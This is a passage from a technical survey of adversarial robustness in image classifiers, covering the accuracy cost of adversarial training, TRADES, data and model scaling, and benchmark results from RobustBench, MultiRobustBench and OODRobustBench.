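The distances between images, however, do not show whether the usual budgets are that large. Under ℓ∞, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single value. Two CIFAR-10 images are therefore at least 0.212 apart if one colour value differs by 54 levels out of 255, and almost any two distinct photographs differ by that much somewhere. Data from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues are also widely separated. In a set of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features, all pairs with opposite labels will almost certainly differ by more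 than 3 in at least one feature, while twice the budget is only 0.12. By the argument about distances, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for that finite set, but the theorem still rules one out for new examples from the same source.

Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem covers all possible images of each class, while they measured only the images in a data set. Applying the theorem to new images therefore requires assuming that the data set represents all possible images well. Their measurement on test images only partly supports that assumption. It shows that test images are separated from training images of other classes, but not that they lie closer to their own class, which the classifier would need in order to label them correctly.

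Robustness does not require separation either. The two clouds in the task of Schmidt and colleagues also have no outer limit and therefore overlap, yet a classifier with at most 1% robust error exists. Inputs fall in the overlap so rarely that it hardly affects accuracy. Robustness depends on how often an input with one label can be turned into something that looks typical of another, and the smallest distance in a sample is a poor measure of that.

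Human vision gives a more direct reason to think that photographs can be classified both robustly and accurately. People recognise the altered panda as a panda, and their judgement largely determines which labels count as correct. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score lower than the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. They added that even where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may get part of their accuracy from such features and lose that accuracy when adversarial training removes them.

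Both sides accept that robust classifiers are hard to find. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small, since their adversarially trained network classified the training images almost perfectly under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data. Computation may be another obstacle. Yang and colleagues cite an example by Bubeck and colleagues in which finding a robust and accurate classifier takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate.

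## What training experiments show about the accuracy cost

Theory has not settled whether image classifiers must trade accuracy for robustness on photographs. Experiments can measure how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy in practice by comparing the same network after normal training and after adversarial training. This section focuses on adversarial training because defensive distillation changed clean accuracy by little more than a percentage point in its designers' own tests.

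### One network, two ways of training

Tsipras and colleagues ran this comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at several perturbation budgets. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) contains the same comparison for ImageNet with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. All the budgets below are ℓ∞ limits, and the training attack was PGD.

| Data set | Budget ε | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Difference in points |
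|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.36% | +0.05 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.31% | 98.99% | −0.32 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% | −1.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | −2.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | −5.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | −12.63 |
| ImageNet | 0.5/255 | 75.80% | 73.73% | −2.07 |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 75.80% | 72.05% | −3.75 |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | 75.80% | 69.10% | −6.70 |
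| ImageNet | 4/255 | 75.80% | 63.86% | −11.94 |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 75.80% | 54.53% | −21.27 |

The loss of clean accuracy grows steadily with the perturbation budget ε. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of ε slightly more than doubled the loss, and on ImageNet each doubling multiplied it by about 1.8. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, accuracy was essentially unchanged, rising by 0.05 percentage points, or five digits in 10,000.

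Adversarial training at 8/255 lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 12.6 points but raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.9%. Small budgets gave a better tradeoff. With an ℓ2 budget of 20/255, clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points and accuracy under attack rose from 45.6% to 84.7%.

A small loss of clean accuracy can also mean that the training has failed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for one-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tested with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Plain FGSM training produced a network with 84.89% clean accuracy and no robustness, while FGSM training from a random start gave 80.14% clean and 35.77% robust accuracy. The first network had higher clean accuracy because catastrophic overfitting had left it undefended.

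An adversarially trained network can score lower on ImageNet and still do better on another task. In the ImageNet experiments, the researchers also retrained only the last layer of each ResNet-50 to classify CIFAR-10 images. The normally trained network reached 78.16% clean accuracy, while the network adversarially trained at 8/255 reached 93.68%, although it had been 21 points worse on ImageNet. When they retrained all the layers, normal training gave 97.14% and adversarial training gave 98.01%.

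### TRADES and the choice of how much to pay

The simplest way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy is to train on clean and adversarial images together. Tsipras and colleagues trained on equal shares of each, using CIFAR-10 and perturbations of up to 8/255. Clean accuracy rose from 79.57% to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell by nearly as much, from 41.93% to 37.56%.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made this exchange explicit. They split the robust error, the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

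$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error R_nat is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error R_bdy is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an allowed change can push them across. In the invented example of ten photographs at the start, the adversarially trained model got two wrong without an attack and three more under attack. Its natural error was therefore 20% and its boundary error 30%, and its robust error, the sum of the two, was 50%.

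Ordinary PGD training does not separate the two parts, because it only compares the output for the attacked image with the correct label. The method of Zhang and colleagues, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{x'}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

where x′ ranges over all images within the budget around x. The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the network's output away from its output on the clean image, whether or not that output was right. The training attack starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the image itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

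The weight 1/λ determines how heavily training penalizes instability. Zhang and colleagues illustrated its two extremes with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and labels that alternate in stripes of width ε. A very low weight leads to a classifier that follows the stripes. It makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of a boundary. A very high weight leads to a classifier that always answers "positive". Its natural error is 50%, and its robust error is the same because no attack can change its answer.

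On real images, changing the weight has a more gradual effect. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and ResNet-18, an 18-layer network from the same family as ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and attacked both with PGD.

| Weight 1/λ | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41% | 91.09% | 91.31% | 26.53% |
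| 0.2 | 99.38% | 92.18% | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 99.35% | 93.21% | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 99.28% | 94.75% | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 99.29% | 95.45% | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 4 | 99.16% | 95.65% | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 99.16% | 95.65% | 81.72% | 50.64% |

On CIFAR-10, each point of clean accuracy lost brought a smaller gain in robust accuracy as the robustness weight increased. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raised robust accuracy by 11.2 points. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points. On MNIST, clean accuracy changed by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights.

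TRADES also seemed to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On a wide residual network (a ResNet with more units per layer), a weight of 1 gave 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, both higher than the 87.30% and 47.04% of Mądry and colleagues' model under the same kind of attack. A weight of 6 gave 84.92% and 56.61%. Later comparisons make the advantage look smaller. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports results for several methods on the same ResNet-18, tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. PGD training had 79.38% clean and 48.68% robust accuracy, and TRADES had 80.53% and 49.42%. The adjustable weight may therefore be more useful than any gain at a given setting.

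That comparison also includes friendly adversarial training, which stops the training attack soon after it finds an error and so trains on milder examples. It reached 84.36% clean accuracy, five points more than PGD training, while its robust accuracy at 8/255 was only half a point lower. At 16/255, its robust accuracy was nearly three points lower, 14.22% against 17.00%. So part of the usual loss in clean accuracy comes from training on stronger perturbations than the stated budget requires, though training on them gives some protection beyond that budget.

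*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varies the attack strength during training by drawing each example's budget at random from a range that includes zero. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 92.08% accuracy on clean images and 43.45% on images attacked at 8/255. TRADES, at a weight of 0.6, had about the same robust accuracy but 87.50% clean accuracy. This would be a large improvement over TRADES if the attacks were equally strong and the network had to handle both clean and attacked images without being told the budget.

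### Features that predict well but break easily

TRADES controls the drop in accuracy but doesn't explain why it happens. Tsipras and colleagues had attributed it to the loss of predictive but fragile patterns, which they had built into their artificial task. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for such patterns in standard image datasets in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

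Researchers used trained networks to build two new training sets. For the "robust" set, they altered the pixels of an unrelated starting image step by step until an adversarially trained network represented it the same way as a real training image. The new image then contained the features that the robust network used and little else. They built the "non-robust" set the same way, but with a normally trained network. A new network trained normally on the robust set had good robustness, although it had never seen an adversarial example. When a network was trained on the non-robust set, it still classified ordinary test images well, even though its training images contained only the fragile patterns.

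The second result matters most for the accuracy penalty. If fragile patterns alone are enough for good accuracy on real test images, they carry information about the class, and a network that ignores them has less information to use. This is also consistent with the penalty growing with ε, since a larger ε lets the attacker reverse more of these patterns.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such patterns should be called useful, since Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained with labels on the same task. A pattern might help classifiers of that kind and be worthless for any other purpose. But the networks that lose accuracy are classifiers of that kind, so the objection is stronger against the general theory of adversarial examples than against this account of the accuracy penalty. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that fragile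 features can support accuracy, but not how much of the 12.6-point drop on CIFAR-10 came from losing them.

### Too few training images

A shortage of data can cause adversarial training to reduce clean accuracy even if no useful feature is fragile. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) constructed a "staircase" problem in which the best possible predictor is also robust, but adversarial training still does worse than normal training when there are few examples.

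A simplified example shows how adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy. Suppose the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, and almost all inputs are whole numbers, with a few slightly to either side. With training points at 2, 3 and 9, normal training can fit a straight line, which is also right at 6. Adversarial training requires the same output just to the left and right of each training point, so the curve must have a flat step at 2, 3 and 9. A curve flexible enough for that can be far off at 6, where no training point constrains it. With many more training points, the curve becomes the full staircase, which is more accurate than the line because it is also right for the inputs slightly to either side of whole numbers.

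The staircase problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, and poor optimisation cannot be the cause of the accuracy penalty. The data also doesn't contain the kind of conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues analysed, so more examples would remove the penalty.

Deep networks show a related weakness during adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further training keeps lowering the robust loss on training images but raises it on test images. They called this robust overfitting. Under normal training, deep networks show surprisingly little overfitting of this kind. Stopping early reduced a CIFAR-10 network's robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4% under an ℓ2 attack of size 128/255. With early stopping, the original PGD training matched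 the robust accuracy of the newer methods of the time, which is another reason to doubt that those methods had improved much on it.

Robust overfitting does not itself cause the clean-accuracy penalty. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes clean accuracy as stable while robustness on the test set declines. The network's clean accuracy is already reduced before it loses some of its robustness.

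The amount of data needed for robust training depends on the task. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes PGD training on subsets of 1,000 to 27,000 images and on full data sets. Networks trained on small subsets classified attacked training images well but attacked test images poorly. On most variants of MNIST, robust test accuracy rose with subset size and levelled off at 27,000 images, less than half of the full training set. MNIST therefore seems to have enough data for robust training, which may partly explain why its loss of clean accuracy is so small.

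### Very small samples

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they trained on small subsets of the data, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the gain shrank and then became a loss. Adversarial examples serve as additional training images, and when images are scarce, learning to ignore small changes also helps the network classify clean ones. This may also explain why Goodfellow and colleagues saw clean accuracy improve on MNIST, where ignoring small changes does little harm to accuracy.

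Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, found that adversarial training can reduce even accuracy under attack, which it is meant to improve. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and let the attacker cover a square of 2 × 2 pixels in the images. Compared with normal training, adversarial training lowered the error under this attack when the subsets were large but raised it when they were small.

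They demonstrated this for what they call directed attacks, which target the part of the image that carries information about the class, such as by covering a bird's head rather than spreading faint noise over the whole picture. If training keeps weakening the signal that identifies the bird and there are few training images, the network can fit them more easily using an accidental feature, such as a patch of background. That feature fails on new images with or without an attack. The finding does not extend to the usual ℓ∞ training on full data sets, where adversarial training clearly raises robust accuracy.

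### Larger networks

If a robust classifier has to draw a more complicated boundary than an ordinary one, a larger network should lose less clean accuracy when trained adversarially. Mądry and colleagues had found that small networks gained robustness only by losing clean accuracy. The ImageNet experiments directly test this prediction, because the researchers trained networks of three sizes both normally and adversarially with the same procedure.

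| Network | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, ε = 4/255 | Penalty | Clean accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 52.49% | 17.30 | 42.11% | 27.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 63.86% | 11.94 | 54.53% | 21.27 |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | 76.97% | 68.41% | 8.56 | 60.82% | 16.15 |

At 4/255, the widest of these networks lost half as much clean accuracy to adversarial training as the smallest. The results for an ℓ2 budget of 3 also include a ResNet-50 four times as wide, which lost 8.2 points, compared with 16.7 for ResNet-18. The loss shrinks mostly because adversarially trained networks improve more with size. Doubling the width of ResNet-50 added 1.2 points of clean accuracy with normal training and 4.6 with adversarial training at 4/255.

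Using a larger network raises both robustness and clean accuracy, whereas changing the weight in TRADES trades one for the other. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, a ResNet-18 reached about 80% clean and 49–50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the same method, a much larger wide residual network, which also trained for longer, reached 85.36% and 56.17%. But when Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained a range of networks in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, they found that larger ones did not bring proportionate gains in robustness.

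### More images, real and generated

Robust self-training addresses the data shortage more directly. A normally trained network guesses labels for a large collection of unlabelled images, and adversarial training then uses these images together with the labelled ones. Raghunathan and colleagues reported that this removed most of the penalty they had studied. TRADES suits unlabelled images because its second term needs no label.

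CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and suitable additional photographs are not always available. Wang and colleagues (2023) instead generated new images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures by removing the noise in steps. They trained it on CIFAR-10 itself, so the method needs no additional photographs. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), all the top models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, now use generated data.

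Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go. They adversarially trained eight sizes of wide residual network, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect generator. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss:

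$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Lower-quality images increase B and E. The loss is the TRADES loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images.

According to the formula, the previous record holder, by Wang and colleagues, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computation, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network of 267 million. The best network in the study, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy.

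These gains required a lot of computation. With ten attack steps per image, one iteration of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as a normal one, and the best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. That is about a fortieth of the study's rule-of-thumb estimate for Llama-7b, a language model with nearly seven billion parameters, although the network only sorts 32 × 32 pixel images into ten classes.

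### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also used the formula to extrapolate beyond the sizes they could train. Robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is very uncertain, but it suggests that size and data alone won't close the gap.

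To find out where the ceiling comes from, the researchers had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 altered test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Average human accuracy on the whole test set was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling, assuming that people would classify all the other altered images correctly. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because too few raters could recognise the labelled class. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a clear picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%. Three raters from one team are a small sample, so the exact figures could easily change with others.

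Changes within the attack budget made about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images unrecognisable as their class. This weakens the argument by Yang and colleagues that CIFAR-10 images are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. Preliminary tests by Bartoldson and colleagues indicated that the attacks used in training can produce such images too. A network then learns, for example, to label a picture "deer" when it has been changed to look like a cat, which could plausibly lower its accuracy on clean pictures of cats. Nobody has measured how much of the accuracy penalty arises in this way.

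### Work since the scaling study

Huang and colleagues trained classifiers using the diffusion model's internal representations as well as its generated images. The model forms these representations as it removes noise from a picture. A simple classifier trained on them resists small perturbations better than a normally trained network does, though far less well than an adversarially trained one. The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards the classifier when its representation of an attacked image matches the diffusion model's representation. They used the diffusion model only during training, so the finished classifier runs no more slowly. They reported that the added term improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, beyond the gains from generated images.

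*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) sets a limit on the accuracy penalty and measures the computation needed to stay within it. The experiments use Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, as spam filters. Adversarial training continues until the attack succeeds at most 10% of the time, and accuracy on unmodified messages may fall by no more than 2 points. For a model with N parameters, the computation required grew as N^0.60, more slowly than the computation used for the original training. As a share of that original computation, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Training on a weaker attack did not reach the target at any model size. Spam filtering is a two-class task on which the models already scored at least 90%, so a small penalty there is weak evidence about the penalty on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

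### How much of the penalty is left

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the remedies removed most of the measured loss in clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' wide residual network had 95.29% clean accuracy with normal training and 85.49% with PGD training, a loss of 9.8 points. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network had 93.68% clean accuracy, 1.6 points below Zhang and colleagues' normally trained network, and its robust accuracy was more than 25 points higher than that of early PGD-trained networks.

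The 1.6-point gap probably understates the accuracy still lost to adversarial training, because the normally trained network was smaller than the robust one and was trained on only the original 50,000 images. The best normally trained classifiers of any design reach about 99.5% on CIFAR-10, which would make the gap 5.8 points, but they differ from the robust network in many ways besides the absence of adversarial training. Isolating its effect would require a network of the same size as the best robust one, trained normally on the same 500 million samples, and that comparison is missing.

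Robust models still lose substantial clean accuracy on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 published robust models at 4/255 with normally trained networks of the same design and found an average loss of 8.5 points of clean accuracy. That average includes older models that lacked the newer remedies. Reproducing the CIFAR-10 approach on ImageNet would take far more computation, because ImageNet has much larger images and a hundred times as many classes. Huang and colleagues generated 4 million images for their ImageNet experiments, compared with up to 50 million for CIFAR-10.

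## Comparisons across many published models

Benchmarks that run the same attack on dozens of published models make the models' robust accuracies comparable and show whether a pattern holds across research groups. But a model from 2024 is usually larger than one from 2019 and trained on more images with a newer method, so its higher score could come from any or all of these differences.

These comparisons are evidence about adversarial training. The main leaderboard lists no network protected by defensive distillation alone, and its rules would probably exclude one because they require generally nonzero gradients.

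### How RobustBench tests a model

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced the RobustBench leaderboard in *RobustBench* because researchers had published more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and it was often unclear which defences worked. They require nonzero gradients and exclude defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, since these often only obscure the gradient.

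The leaderboard's standard test, AutoAttack, has no settings for the tester to tune. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient. An image counts toward a model's score only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

Croce and colleagues demonstrate a shortened version on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The adversarially trained network in their example classifies 46 of the 50 correctly without an attack and 29 (58%) under ordinary PGD. The first AutoAttack component causes errors on 19 of the 46, and the second causes an error on one of the remaining 27, so robust accuracy is 26 out of 50, or 52%.

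*RobustBench* cites a large study in which AutoAttack lowered almost all of the originally reported robust accuracies. Under AutoAttack, the network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they reported. Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network drops further, from 56.61% to 53.08%. Four other published defences have clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies of at most 1.35% under AutoAttack.

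AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The bound is tight for one small network that was trained so its robustness could be proved. The network scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, and its proven robust accuracy is at least 32.24%. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and no such check exists for the large networks at the top of the leaderboard.

AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by more than two percentage points for at least four of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench. One of them uses MeanSparse, a step that designers add to a trained network to remove small variations in its internal values. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to raise the network's robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%. An adaptive attack that approximated the gradient of the added step, as Athalye and colleagues had done with thermometer encoding, lowered the figure to 68.94%, so MeanSparse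 may have made the network less robust. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has measured, but researchers have tested few entries with attacks designed for them.

### Standings in spring 2026

The table uses copies of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from 2 April 2026 and the ImageNet table from 22 May 2026. The figures for late 2020 come from an old edition of RobustBench. The ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

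| Data set | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Normally trained wide residual network | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Leader in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Leader in April 2026 (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | Normally trained ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
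| ImageNet | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ImageNet | Leader in May 2026 (Swin-L, a large transformer) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

On both data sets, the best robust accuracy is about 30 points higher than the early entry's. Nearly three quarters of the CIFAR-10 gain had come by late 2020. The leaderboard may lag behind current research, since the newest models that Bunzel found on it date from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images. That is 11 points above the leader in the RobustBench table, but the figure comes from the model's designers and the table does not include it.

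The ImageNet leader has higher clean accuracy than the normally trained ResNet-50, but it uses Swin-L, a much stronger design, so the comparison doesn't show whether making it robust lowered its clean accuracy. Besides the 8.5-point gap on ImageNet, Bunzel found that clean accuracy fell by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the average loss was 4.0 points. These averages cover only about half of the 186 robust models, because the rest had no published figure for exactly the same design.

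Some entries recover much of this loss by combining a normally trained network with an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-100, the best adversarially trained network by itself has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, a combination whose robust network is the same size, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is nearly eight points higher and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower, but it has to run two networks on every image.

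### Separating method, data and size

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the ten highest-ranked entries average 93.5% clean accuracy, while those ranked 70 to 79, with robust accuracies between 44% and 53%, average 86.0%. All of the top ten rely on at least 20 million generated images, and none of the lower ten lists any. The extra images raise both clean and robust accuracy, so comparing these entries hides the loss of clean accuracy that appears when researchers train the same network with and without the defence.

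Pairs of entries that differ in only a few respects are more informative. The first row below compares two wide residual networks of the same size, from different research groups, both trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images. Each other row compares two networks from a single paper.

| What differs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training method, 2018 and 2022 | 87.14% → 85.32% | 44.04% → 58.04% |
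| Additional training images | 85.29% → 91.10% | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| Network size | 87.33% → 88.54% | 60.73% → 64.20% |

Better training methods added 14 points of robust accuracy in this pair but did not raise clean accuracy. Another 2022 method, which alters the training images more heavily, reached 88.71% clean and 57.81% robust accuracy with a network of the same size, so some methods improve both. Extra images gave the largest gain in clean accuracy. The comparison in the first row is the least reliable because the two groups may have differed in details such as training time.

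These comparisons use the kind of attack the networks were trained on, so they cannot show whether a network with 73% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks also resists changes in colour or distortions of shape.

### Benchmarks with unforeseen attacks

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, with four new attacks, to test defences against changes that defenders had not trained against. The defences they tested had little robustness to these unforeseen attacks. They concluded that the usual ℓ∞ tests give a narrow account of robustness.

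*MultiRobustBench* (2023), by Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, tests 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including ℓp perturbations, spatial distortions and colour changes. Each type is applied at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. Average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing against the attack that lowered its accuracy most.

Average and worst-case robustness measure different things. An attacker who can choose freely will use the type of change that the model resists least, so progress against the other types does not help. However, the worst case also depends on which attacks a benchmark includes and how strong they are. If one attack defeats every model, the worst case no longer distinguishes good defences from bad ones.

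In the largest comparison, *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran about 60,700 evaluations on 706 models. They took 187 of the models from RobustBench and other publications and trained the rest themselves. Most are CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, or ImageNet models trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

One part of the benchmark tests models against the attack used in training, but on different images. It has 23 dataset shifts: four alternative image collections for CIFAR-10, four for ImageNet, and 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, blur and noise. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 27 points for ImageNet models. The drop varied widely. One method lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9 for that corruption.

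Adversarial training can also make a network less accurate on some kinds of corrupted images, even without an attack. In an example by Croce and colleagues with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in heavy fog, a normally trained network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. They also report that adversarial training helps on average across all corruption types.

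The other part of *OODRobustBench* keeps the original test images and changes the attack. It uses six kinds of unseen attack:

- the training norm with a larger budget;
- a different ℓp norm;
- ReColor, which changes the colours of an image;
- StAdv, which moves pixels slightly and so bends the shapes;
- PPGD and LPA, two attacks that stay within a limit on perceptual distance, the kind of measure that Laidlaw and colleagues used for training.

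Under these attacks, average robust accuracy fell by 18 points for the CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞, 22 for the ImageNet models and 42 for the CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2.

### Why robustness rises with the training attack but stays below it

Across the CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, robustness to the training attack predicts average robustness to the six unseen attacks fairly well. Li and colleagues found an R² of 0.84, meaning that a linear relation to the first accounts for 84% of the variation in the second. For individual attacks, R² differed greatly.

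| Unseen attack | R², CIFAR-10 | R², ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Larger ℓ∞ budget | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ℓ2 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| ReColor | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| PPGD | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| StAdv | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| LPA | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Robustness to the training attack predicts robustness to other ℓp attacks and to recolouring, but it predicts much less about robustness to spatial distortions and almost nothing about robustness to LPA. A model can therefore become more robust on average without becoming any safer against the type of attack it resists least, which is consistent with the results of *MultiRobustBench*.

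A high R² also leaves open how much robustness carries over. If every model kept exactly half its robust accuracy under a new attack, R² would be 1, although half the protection would be gone. For CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞, Li and colleagues fitted one line to the two ℓp attacks and another to the remaining four. With r as the robust accuracy under the training attack, in per cent, the lines are

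$$r_{\ell_p}=13.1+0.66\,r\qquad\qquad r_{\text{other}}=0.7+0.37\,r$$

The average of the two lines, weighted by the number of attacks, is about 4.8 + 0.47r. Each additional point of robust accuracy under the training attack is therefore associated with about half a point more under unseen attacks, so robustness to unseen attacks rises while the gap widens. A 2020 network by Wong and colleagues had 43.3% robust accuracy under the training attack and 24.8% under unseen attacks, a gap of 18.5 points. A 2023 network by Wang and colleagues had 70.8% and 35.8%, a gap of 35 points.

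This relation does not show that training harder against ℓ∞ attacks improves robustness to unseen attacks. More training images, for example, improved both kinds of robustness, and that alone could make them rise together. Making the network larger greatly increased robustness to the training attack but added little against unseen attacks, so large models fell below the line. The pattern is also compatible with the experiments in which training a network against one type of change made it more vulnerable to another, because a trend across hundreds of models need not hold for each one.

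### The extrapolated limit and the methods above the trend

Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness to its training attack. At r = 100, the combined line for CIFAR-10 gives about 52%. The three groups of models have these predicted limits:

| Models | Limit with shifted images | Limit under unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ | 66% | 52% |
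| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ | 43% | 52% |

The predictions assume that a straight line fitted to existing models holds up to 100%, although the best CIFAR-10 model in the study reached only about 71%. The limits for unseen attacks also depend on which attacks are chosen and how strong they are. The 52% would be higher with a milder LPA attack or more ℓp norms in the set. The published version of *OODRobustBench* (2024) also reports a test of the prediction, and repeats that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under such shifts.

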